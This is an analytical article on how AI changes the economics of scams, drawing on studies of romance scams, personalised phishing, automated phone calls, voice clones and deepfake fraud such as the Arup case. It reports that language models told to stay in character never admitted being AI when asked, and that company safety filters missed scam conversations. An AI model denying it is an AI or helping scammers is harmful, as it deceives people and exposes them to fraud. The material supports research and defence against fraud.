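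Companies would find it even harder to block a romance scam, because the scammer does nothing but chat for weeks. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 conversations covering the early stages of such a scam and ran them through safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters correctly detected none of them. They flagged a few, but for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's filter, for example, labeled a harmless compliment as harassment. Meta's filter did flag 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, where the threats are easy to spot.

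The researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stay in character, then asked them whether they were human. They used five versions of the question, 20 times each, and no reply disclosed that the model was AI.

### Does the software persuade people?

The best evidence on this comes from a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which 22 people each texted with two strangers on WhatsApp, one a person and the other an AI agent. The participants, mostly from a university community, thought that both were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

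Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks. They began with small talk and moved on to more personal subjects over the week. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. In a real scam, the target would sign up to the fake trading platform at this point.

A chatbot connected directly to WhatsApp would have replied instantly with long, perfect paragraphs, so the researchers built software that waited a few minutes, split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and went offline at night. The software also kept a summary of each day's conversation and, if the participant went quiet, decided whether a friendly message would be welcome.

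*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes the same difficulty with agents that pose as victims to engage scammers. Early versions wrote so stiffly that some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI, but newer open models did better.

In the WhatsApp experiment, 46% of participants installed the app for the AI partner, compared with 18% for the human one. Participants also rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Several commented on how attentive the AI had been, and one called its company "almost addictive".

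The 46% and 18% correspond to about ten people and four people, a difference of only about six. The partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that it said it had helped to improve and had been mentioning since the fifth day. Some participants may just have found the productivity app more useful, or wanted to do their partner a favour.

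The human partners were also beginners. They came from the university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their normal jobs. A worker in a scam compound has months of practice and may face punishment for missing a quota. The researchers accept that real scammers would probably have done better, which would narrow the gap.

The request was also harmless, since installing a free app takes some trust, but far less than sending a stranger your savings. Participants had promised to keep chatting, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have ignored the AI's first message or blocked it after two days. That gap matters for the invented scam, where most of the extra repliers drop out.

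When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since people who learn the truth reinterpret oddities they had explained away. But the clues may also have been good enough for anyone with a reason to look for them to identify the AI. If so, the same agent would do worse as people come to expect AI in their messages.

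The experiment may also understate the danger. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. The participants were educated and probably more used to technology than most people scammers contact.

The experiment still suggests where the AI's advantage might come from. Most participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of the messages they wrote. It may have won their trust more by always being available than by choosing better words. A human scammer with dozens of chats open has to divide his attention. If that explanation is right, conversational skill partly depends on follow-up cost, because software can keep up every conversation without neglecting the others.

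An earlier paper, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), tested phone calls in a role-play with 240 people. An AI caller named ViKing tried to get information from them, such as a secretary's password or a chief executive's direct number, and succeeded with 124. The success rate fell significantly when participants had clearer instructions to protect the information, although some still gave it away. The secrets were made up, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. As in the WhatsApp study, nobody stood to lose money.

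Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that people will reliably notice they are talking to software or refuse what it asks. They don't measure what share of people who reply to real scams would pay a machine compared with a person. In the invented scam, though, the scammer would make more money even if software were only half as persuasive as a person. The better message would then bring in 150 payers and $300,000, and the conversations would cost $3,000. With human staff and the original message, he made $200,000.

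### What scam compounds do with it

Interviews by Gressel and colleagues suggest that scam compounds haven't replaced their workers with machines, even if automated conversation is this cheap. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

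From late 2024, the interviews also covered AI. All 34 people interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day in their work. They pasted in a target's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate their own drafts or rewrite them in the style of, say, an upper-class professional. They used face-swapping software for the occasional video call.

Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation. Some groups were using models to write many variations of the "wrong number" greeting, or testing whether one worker could handle several AI-written chats at once. Nobody reported a scam in which software built the whole relationship. Ling Li, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that AI was already writing and sending the first messages in some centres, and might eventually take over the later steps.

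The timing of the messages offers a little evidence of this. *Victim as a Service* recorded when scammers wrote to its fake victims. Few messages arrived in the early morning, and most came between 2 and 6 in the afternoon, with the highest volume on Mondays. That looks like people working shifts, but it isn't proof, because software can also send messages only during office hours, as the agent in the WhatsApp experiment did.

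In the Myanmar division, 87% of about 300 staff handled contact and conversation, so software that did all of this work would leave about 39 people. The work suits software well because it is done in text, and workers described copying lines from scripts. But the 87% figure comes from a single division, and other gangs may divide the work differently.

Insiders said gangs had not automated mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. This is surprising given Squire's prices. But the interviews took place a year or more before Squire's tests, when good models cost more, and gangs may have been counting the cost of developing a system as well as running it. Trafficked workers may also receive almost no pay, and many are charged for their keep until they fall into debt.

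But pay is only part of what a worker costs. Neal Jetton, who leads INTERPOL's cybercrime directorate, pointed out in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) that gangs also have to bring people into a country, traffic them to another and bribe officials. He had not seen trafficking fall because of AI, but expected gangs to need fewer "worker bees" over time. They would still need recruiters and people to run the technology and handle the money.

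For now, the gangs seem to be using AI to get more out of each worker. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a C4ADS investigation with the Associated Press, examined software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program put a worker's chats from 15 platforms on a single screen and suggested or sent replies automatically. It also kept track of targets so that workers could pass them to each other. In the invented scam, such tools would cut the cost of a conversation from $20 to perhaps $5 or $2, which is already below the $10 at which the better message starts to pay.

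### When a person still has to close

Gangs running romance-investment scams seem determined to keep senior workers for the final push for money, and all the insiders described this arrangement. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The senior worker has to deal with the victim's sudden doubts while managing the fake trading platform. Gressel and colleagues expect this to remain a human job even after software does most of the talking.

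In a scam like this, the gang pays for follow-up by both the software and a senior worker, or closer. The closer's time is expensive, so the gang still wants to avoid people who will never pay. But it no longer needs an implausible opening to put them off, because the software can talk to everyone who replies, find out about their jobs, savings and doubts, and pass only the best prospects to the closer.

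Suppose each chat with the software costs $0.10, each person passed to a closer costs another $200, and the software passes on 90% of the people who would pay. The scam's profit then depends on how many of the others the software passes on by mistake.

| | Original message | More convincing message |
|---|---|---|
| Payers passed to a closer | 180 | 270 |
| Non-payers passed on, if the software passes 2% of them | 196 | 594 |
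| Profit | $283,800 | $364,200 |
| Non-payers passed on, if the software passes 10% of them | 980 | 2,970 |
| Profit | $127,000 | −$111,000 |

The more convincing message earns more if the chat screens targets accurately. If it doesn't, closers spend their time on people who never pay, and the cruder message earns more, as it did when every conversation cost $20. Herley's argument therefore still applies wherever people do part of the work. Cheap conversation lets the chat do the sorting instead of the first message, but only if the chat is accurate enough.

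The software is more likely to sort targets well than Herley's scammer was, because it can ask questions. A gang that has run thousands of chats also has records of who paid, which it could use to improve its screening. Human workers already screen on the same information. Nobody has published figures on how accurately they screen or whether software does it better.

Payment size also matters. If each victim sends $20,000 instead of $2,000, the better message is more profitable in both cases, because the closers' time becomes a small expense. Romance-investment scams often bring in at least that much per victim, so they can be profitable even when closers waste a lot of time. The number of skilled closers is more likely to limit them. If software multiplies the conversations by ten, the gang needs ten times as much closing to take full advantage.

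Fake victims would hurt a gang mainly by wasting its closers' time, since a chat wasted on the software costs only $0.10. A scambaiting agent that passed the screening and reached a closer would waste $200 each time. To do that, it would need to look like a wealthy, trusting person for weeks, which is harder than keeping a scammer busy for an afternoon.

Small scams that end in a single payment don't need a person to take over and close the deal. In Squire's simulation, the same model answered the buyer's first question and collected the money. If software changes which messages are worth sending, the change should appear first in scams like this one, where holding the conversation used to cost more than the victim would pay.

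## Do better written or personalised messages catch more people?

When each conversation takes little time or money, the best opening message for a scammer is the one that gets the most replies. AI might improve that message by making it better written and by tailoring it to the recipient. Most of the evidence comes from phishing emails. Many employers send fake ones to their staff as training, which lets researchers test different emails on thousands of people and count who clicks the link.

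Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the first large test of AI-personalised phishing, on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They published it as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

### Four kinds of email

The researchers gave their software only each person's email address. The software searched the web for the address, read the first five results and wrote a profile of the person. It then picked a suitable sender from a list of invented people at fake conferences, research institutes and training programmes, and wrote an email from that sender. Every step used small AI models on the researchers' own hardware, since a scammer might not want an AI company to see what he was doing. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about 3 cents.

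The search found information on 4,010 employees. Most of them got an email that the software had personalised. Another 100, picked at random, got one that a senior security researcher had personalised by hand, with five minutes to read about the person and two minutes to write.

Nearly everyone else got one of two generic emails. The first was a password-reset message that closely followed a human-written template from the university's earlier training. GPT-4o wrote the second, which invited people to a staff survey.

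| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalised emails is a share of emails sent, while its other three rates are shares of emails delivered. The table uses emails delivered throughout.

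Having AI personalise the email nearly tripled the clicks, but using it to write a generic email did not increase them. Czybik and colleagues' review of past work describes an earlier university test with 9,129 recipients, which also found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones but did not beat them.

This is weaker evidence about the effect of better writing than it looks. The human-written template was already competent, so the experiment compared two well-written emails and doesn't show how much a scammer gains by replacing clumsy German with fluent German. Staff may also have recognised the template from earlier training, which should have given the AI-written email an advantage, but it still did no better.

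The click rates would be different in a real attack. Better models would probably have increased the number of clicks. The university had told all staff to expect phishing tests and had sent them training material a week before the emails began, which probably reduced the number of clicks. However, it also set its spam filter to let every email through. These conditions applied to all four kinds of email, so they affect the comparison less than they affect the rates.

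The human-personalised emails did best by a wide margin, even allowing for the small sample of 99. Their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%. The researcher had the same kind of public information as the software and used the same invented senders, so the advantage must have come from the researcher's choices about what to mention and how.

### How much did the personal details add?

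"Nearly tripled" overstates the software's effect, because most of the generic emails went to people the search had found nothing about. Those people clicked less, and some of them may hardly use their university accounts.

The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public profiles. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. Personalisation raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that figure, and to about 1.5 times the rate for the AI-written generic email alone.

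The gain also depended on how long a profile the software had written.

| Length of profile | Personalised by AI | Generic, both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a personalised email. Personalisation raised their click rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

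Czybik and colleagues blame the models. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and drifted further from the person's actual interests, so the emails became vaguer. But the measured differences are small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% of the words in a shorter one.

The recipients may also have been different. Academics with long public records probably get many real and fake conference invitations, and may have learned to ignore them. General caution is a less likely explanation, because they clicked on the generic emails about as often as their colleagues did.

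### When details make people suspicious

A longer profile also gives the software more chances to get something wrong. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to different amounts of detail in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 American workers for their employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. The workers knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

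| What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Across 1,436 ratings, each level added about 2.4 points, but only the last clearly increased the share of people who said they would open the link. People judging fake emails for a survey don't behave as they would at work, so the percentages don't measure click rates, but the comparison between levels is still useful.

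Mentioning the coworker seems to have mattered most. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named stranger referred to the coworker, and workers said they would open 47% of these. They said they would open only 12 (21%) of the other 58, a lower rate than for emails that mentioned only the employer. That group is small, and the model chose which emails mentioned the coworker, so other differences between the emails may explain part of the gap. A coworker's name and a current project are also harder to find online than a job title.

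When workers explained their ratings, about a third of their comments on personal details were negative. One email told a worker to bring lesson plans, but the worker wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Another referred to an events team that the worker's employer didn't have. The workers had supplied the facts themselves, so most of these mistakes came from details the model made up. A scammer who got the facts from web searches would introduce more errors.

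Comments on writing style were slightly more negative than positive. Some workers distrusted stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well", and others found the emails too friendly or too formal for their workplace. Fluent text can therefore make a message less convincing if it doesn't sound like the recipient's colleagues.

### One good story can match individual tailoring

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues got much higher click rates in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (phishing aimed at a particular person). They divided 101 volunteers into four groups of about 25. Of those who received an edited spam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

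The volunteers had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists in return for a $5 gift card. The researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", so they were expecting messages from strangers about their interests, and nobody had warned them about phishing. They had also given their university and field, so the software started with two correct facts about each person. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the small ones in Braunschweig. Even the edited spam got about three times the click rate of Braunschweig's generic emails, which suggests that much of the difference came from the participants and what they expected.

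With groups this small, the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experiment shows that the AI and expert emails both did far better than the spam, but not that the two are equally good.

Only the AI tailored its emails to individuals, using each person's projects and collaborators. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, in which a well-known researcher invited the reader to join a project spanning many fields. The email set a deadline and implied that places were limited. About 40% of the people in the AI groups said personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group, but the AI groups clicked no more often.

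Heiding and colleagues expect the single story to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, which seems right. A formatting fault may also have helped the experts. It expanded the link in 11 of their 24 emails, and 8 of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. If the fault caused the difference, the AI emails did better than the email the experts meant to send.

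The AI did better than in an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which involved 112 people. In that experiment, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for persuasion. Models improved between the two experiments, but in the second one the AI also had a detailed profile of each recipient, so the higher click rate can't be attributed to better writing alone.

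### Choosing the lure

In tests run by employers, how many people fall for a phishing email depends heavily on its story, which security trainers call the lure. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Everyone who got a particular lure got the same text.

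| Lure | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared documents (three lures) | 9.0% to 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The best lure got 17 times as many clicks as the worst, a far larger difference than personalisation made in Braunschweig. By comparison, the employer's training for people who clicked lowered later click rates by an average of 1.7 percentage points. One of the researchers, Dameff (2025), concludes in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

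The human-written generic email in Braunschweig is a weak baseline for judging personalisation because it resembled the two worst lures, which were about passwords and logins. The AI-personalised emails were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations, and some academics would probably rather click on an invitation than on a password warning, even if the invitation contained nothing personal. Separating the effect of topic from that of personalisation would require sending the same invitation with and without the personal details. The experts' single email to Heiding's volunteers comes closest to such a test, and it did as well as the tailored ones.

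The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is to spot. It counts visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes and odd links, and separately rates "premise alignment", which is how well the story fits what the recipients normally deal with at work. The vacation-policy email would presumably have high premise alignment, since nearly every employee takes vacations.

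Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, applied the scale to 19 emails and sent one to each of 12,511 employees at a financial technology company. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The hard emails had both fewer warning signs and better-fitting stories, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

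AI can remove the spelling mistakes from any email at almost no cost, so Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will keep working. If every phishing email reads well, differences in click rates will have to come from something else. The hospital results suggest that the story in the email accounts for a large part of them.

A scammer can also reuse a good story on many people, because he needs to know something about the organisation but nothing about each employee. If he sent the ten hospital lures to equal numbers of people, about 12.6% would click. If he then sent everyone else the vacation-policy email, 30.8% of them would click, or 2.4 times as many per email.

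### Personalise, or send more?

A scammer who already has a generic email can pay about 3 cents per person to personalise it, or send the generic version to more people. The Braunschweig figures give a rough price for each option.

| Generic emails used for comparison | Extra clicks per 100 personalised emails | Cost per extra click | Generic emails needed for the same clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-written ones | 6.6 | $0.45 | 2.8 times as many |
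| Both kinds, people with profiles only | 4.5 | $0.66 | 1.8 times as many |
| Both kinds, people with long profiles only | 0.9 | $3.45 | 1.2 times as many |

Personalising emails gains an extra click for about 45 cents, but sending more generic emails may be cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about 1 cent, because spam filters block overused web domains and the scammer has to keep buying new ones. If so, a click from someone with a profile costs about 17 cents with generic emails and 39 cents with personalised ones. Personalising is cheaper only if emailing one more person costs more than about 4 cents.

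This assumes there are more people to email. A scammer who wants to get into one university will soon run out of addresses, and can then personalise messages to catch more people on the same list. He can also keep sending generic emails. At the hospitals, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once after eight months of generic emails.

The cost of each extra click also depends on how many people would have clicked anyway. Employees opening what looks like work email are unusually responsive. In the invented scam from earlier, 1% of people reply to the opening message. If personalisation cost three cents a message and multiplied that rate by 1.8, each extra reply would cost $3.75, well below the $40 that the average reply brings in. If only 1 person in 10,000 replied without personalisation, each extra reply would cost $375. Personalisation is therefore better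 value when aimed at promising targets than at random strangers.

Personalising emails by hand costs more than using software, though not always much more. In the time the Braunschweig researcher took to write 100 emails, the software could have produced about 930 on one graphics card and got around 90 clicks, compared with his 24. But each of his emails was more likely to get a click. At the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $2.25 an hour, paying a person instead of using the software would cost about $1.70 for each additional click. At the American average wage, it would cost about $29. Where labour is very cheap, as in the scam compounds, a skilled writer could still be worth paying for a valuable target.

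Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. In their model, almost all of AI's advantage over human experts comes from speed. Under their middle assumptions, an email brings in about $1.70 on average whether AI or an expert writes it. After labor costs, an AI operator sending one email a minute makes $98 an hour, while an expert sending one every half hour makes $1.20.

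The comparison with generic emails is less fair, because it counts 15 minutes of work for each one. A scammer can write a generic email once and send it to thousands of people. If he sent one a minute, he would make about $19 an hour, and if he sent about 280 an hour, he would match the AI operator's $98. The AI operator could speed up too, but the result would again depend on how many people each of them can reach.

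### From a click to a payment

Nobody loses money by clicking a link in these experiments. In a real attack, the victim usually still has to type in a password or card number, and the scammer has to turn it into money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed figures from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. If each successful attack brings in $136, as they assumed, a click is worth 82 cents at the lowest rate. That is just above the 66 cents that an extra click costs when the comparison includes only people with profiles. But people who click on a phishing email aren't shoppers, and the real rate of payment could be well outside the marketing range.

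Some figures suggest that personalised attacks do much more harm after the click. Czybik and colleagues cite a report by the security company Barracuda Networks, which found that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Personal details may be part of the reason, but attackers also save this effort for people whose accounts are worth breaking into, and they probably work harder once one of those people clicks.

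Personalisation may also change who clicks, as a more believable opening did in the earlier examples. A personalised email that gets 1.8 times as many clicks as a generic one produces more victims only if the people who click on it go on to pay at least 56% as often. No published experiment has measured this.

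## Do cloned voices and faked faces make more people pay?

A scammer can claim in an email to be someone the target knows, but a cloned voice or a faked face can seem to prove it. Most research on these fakes tests whether people can tell them from real voices and faces. That doesn't show whether a better fake makes more people pay, because someone can fail to notice a fake and still refuse to send money, or suspect one and pay anyway.

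### Can people tell?

People are not good at spotting cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 people. About half of them heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

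The other listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" for only 11% of pairs. A scammer needs a voice that passes for a particular person, and a clone does that far more often than a soundalike.

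These listeners had never met the speakers, though, while a mother has known her son's voice for decades. The clips also averaged about five seconds, and listeners were better at telling real voices from AI ones when the clips were longer.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, got a more alarming result with generic AI voices. Their 22 listeners heard AI and human voices read the same scam scripts and labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. But the human recordings may have sounded unnatural. Only two people recorded them, reading from scripts with every "um" written in, and most listeners took five of the eight human clips for AI. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that voice clones sound realistic but, unlike some AI-generated faces, do not seem more human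 than real people.

Faked video has improved quickly. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities (*DF26*, 2026). Some fakes came from two existing collections and others from seven recent video generators.

| Source of the clips | Fake clips called fake | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
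| CelebDF++ collection | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 collection | 69.8% | 27.2% |
| Recent generators | 52.6% | 24.0% |

The viewers called the new fakes fake about twice as often as the real clips, so they could still see something wrong with many of them. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, but people who were only guessing would have called real and fake clips fake equally often. The viewers called 25.2% of the most convincing generator's clips fake, almost the same share as for real footage, so they could not tell those clips from real ones.

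People did better in another video experiment, reported in the 2026 paper *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. They caught 72% of the deepfakes and accepted 79% of the real videos, but they were equally confident about both and could not tell when they were wrong.

Knowing a person's face may not help much in spotting a deepfake. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed people silent celebrity videos, including some of real lookalikes. Viewers identified the lookalikes 95% of the time, but they accepted 27% of the manipulated clips as real, and 32% of those showing famous people. A deepfake of a chief executive might therefore fool people who would probably spot a lookalike actor.

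In a real scam, nobody asks the target to judge whether the caller is fake, which should make fakes harder to detect. But the target can also ask an awkward question or hang up and call back. Participants in these experiments also never had to decide whether to send money.

### Spotting the fake and complying anyway

The ViKing phone trial used ready-made voices, not clones. Of its 240 role-players, 124 gave up the secret, although 82% of all the role-players said after the calls that they had recognised the caller as AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Only about 43 people did not report recognising the AI that early, so at least 81 of those who gave up the secret did. Some may have overstated how soon they noticed, because they answered after the researchers had told them the callers were AI.

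*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* also reports that people who rated the voice as more realistic were more likely to have given up the secret. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and the researchers did not vary the voice at random. Some people may have rated the voice more highly because it had fooled them. Warnings had a clearer effect, reducing the caller's success rate from 77% among people who received none to 33% among those who received the strongest one.

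Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, varied the voice at random. In 2017, they made automated calls to 3,000 Arizona State University staff, who didn't know about the experiment, and asked for the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. Each version of the call went to 300 people. The table counts those who entered digits and did not later say they found the call unconvincing.

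| Story | Voice | Number shown | Taken in, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lawsuit | Synthetic | Washington, DC | 2 |
| Tax lawsuit | Human | Washington, DC | 6 |
| Tax lawsuit | Synthetic | Local | 6 |
| Employer withholding pay | Synthetic | Local | 21 |
| Employer withholding pay | Synthetic | Local, with a department name | 31 |

With the same script, the human voice deceived 6 people and the synthetic voice 2, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The true effect could be zero, or much larger than a tripling. Changing the story from the tax office to the employer, with the same voice and a local number, raised the number of people deceived from 6 to 21, which is unlikely to be chance. As with the phishing emails, a story that fitted the recipients' work made a large difference.

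That experiment compared a synthetic voice with a human one, and the staff knew neither voice. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) is closer to the comparison needed here. Its participants heard a virtual character give the same speech in a clone of a voice they knew, such as their lecturer's, and in an unfamiliar voice. But the researchers measured participants' impressions of the character, not whether they did what it asked.

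No published experiment appears to have tested whether more accurate clones make more people pay. Such a test would vary the quality of the clone, keep the script fixed, and count how many people complied.

Such an experiment would be hard to run. Even with generic voices, Tu and colleagues had to pause their calls for about 12 hours while an ethics board reviewed complaints, and the university's human resources department refused to let them use its name. Imitating people's own managers would probably upset staff more. The experiment would also need about 1,500 people for each version of the voice to have a good chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 5% to 7.5%.

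### Scams that worked without a clone

Phone scammers did not need cloned voices to make people act against their own interests. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, an experiment by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, strangers phoned 48 employees and claimed that their computers were sending spam. Of the employees who had not been through an awareness campaign, 46% followed the callers' instructions to download and run software from an untrusted website. When Tu and colleagues designed their calls, real scammers were already using plainly robotic voices to threaten people with tax lawsuits.

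The family version can work without a voice. In the "Hi Mum" scam, a parent gets a text message from a supposed son or daughter who has a new phone number and urgently needs money. Shaanan Cohney of Melbourne University told the Australian consumer group CHOICE that scams using cloned voices closely follow the same pattern. The target hears a recorded message that includes an excuse for why the relative can't keep talking. The clone has to be convincing only for the length of that message, and panic discourages the parent from checking.

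An excuse can also hide the flaws in a poor clone. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) describes interviews in which one of the two interviewers spoke in a fairly crude synthetic voice. The researchers told some participants that this interviewer had a cold. Participants later explained that the other interviewer was obviously human, that it would have been rude to comment, or that the invitation had come from their own department.

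Voice cloning could still make more people pay, even though older scams succeeded without it. A stranger's voice puts off parents who can tell it isn't their child's, and a good clone might keep some of them on the line. Whether they would then pay is uncertain, as it is for people who receive more convincing emails.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested calls that imitated a relative or friend, with 14 participants in seven pairs. The familiar voice, coming from a trusted number, was highly persuasive. But the researchers don't describe a comparison call in a stranger's voice, so the phone number may explain much of the effect. The participants thought the best defence was for families to agree on a codeword, which would work however good the clone was.

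### The Arup video call

The best evidence that realism matters comes from fraud against employees who know the person being imitated. In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message, apparently from the UK office, that mentioned a confidential transaction. According to HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), the employee suspected phishing but dropped those doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues.

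Police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the scammers had used public video and audio of the people they imitated (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Arup confirmed in a statement quoted by MyJoyOnline that the fraud involved fake voices and images.

This case is unusually informative because the same employee doubted the written message and then believed the call. But the call added more than familiar faces and voices. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) divides the cues that scammers use to win trust into five kinds:

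- biometric cues, such as a familiar voice or face
- institutional cues, such as executive titles
- contextual cues, such as personal details or the name of a project
- social proof, such as other participants on a group call
- provenance cues, such as faked credentials

The paper finds all five in the Arup fraud, but a single case can't show which of them changed the employee's mind. It also can't show how often such calls succeed, because companies have little reason to publicise the ones that fail.

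Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, has since reported a larger loss. A scam at Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank, reportedly cost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. This account doesn't establish that a cloned voice or faked face persuaded him, so the case is weaker evidence about the effect of realism than Arup's.

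The US indictment over fake executives and lawyers alleges a total of about $129 million, more than either case, but spread over many victims. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a scheme that used both faked voices and faked video. The largest single loss listed in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) is about $11.5 million, from a British technology company, which is less than half of what Arup lost.

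An employee might have known the chief executive's voice but had probably never spoken to the outside lawyer, so the second voice only had to sound like a lawyer's. Heaton thinks the second voice was meant to stop anyone from checking.

The indictment also describes a handwritten script for the fake lawyer. According to Brinsa, it included an answer for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed the nondisclosure agreement. The lawyer would say that the boss had expected this question and that nobody else had signed yet, which made asking a colleague feel like going behind the boss's back.

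That line would work in an email too, so it supports the view that secrecy matters more than realism. But secrecy may also make realism more important, because an employee who feels unable to ask a colleague can judge the request by little except whether the caller sounds right.

### Few targets and large payments

The loss equation helps explain why fidelity should matter most in this kind of fraud. Suppose a scammer can find only 20 people who know a particular executive and can each send $1 million. If each has a 2% chance of paying, the expected total loss is $400,000, the same as in the invented mass scam.

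| | Mass scam | Executive fraud |
|---|---|---|
| People the scammer talks to | 10,000 | 20 |
| Share who pay | 2% | 2% |
| Average payment | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Average total loss | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Extra loss if the share who pay doubles | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Most the scammer could spend per person to double it | $40 | $20,000 |

A scammer can put a lot of work into a fake for $20,000, but not for $40. The mass scammer can also get the same $400,000 by sending another million messages, whereas the executive fraudster has nobody left to contact, and one failed attempt may put the whole company on guard. He therefore has to get more out of his 20 targets, and a more convincing impersonation is one way to do that. He could also spend the money on learning about a real deal or writing a better script. Nobody has measured which would work best.

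Cloning a voice is now cheap. Barrington and colleagues mention a service that costs as little as $5 a month. Finding out whom to imitate and who would believe it probably costs more. A clone of someone's daughter is useful against a few relatives, while a clone of a chief executive could work on anyone in the company who can send money.

A famous voice can reach far more people. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters received a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call didn't ask for money, but it shows that a scammer doesn't always have to choose between realism and reach.

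The US case may be another example, since the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Four of the losses Heaton lists range from about $4.6 million to $11.5 million. If the typical loss was $5 million, about 26 companies paid, which would be roughly 1% of 2,000 targets. More companies would have paid if the unlisted losses were smaller. On these figures, the group had few possible targets within each company but could keep trying new companies.

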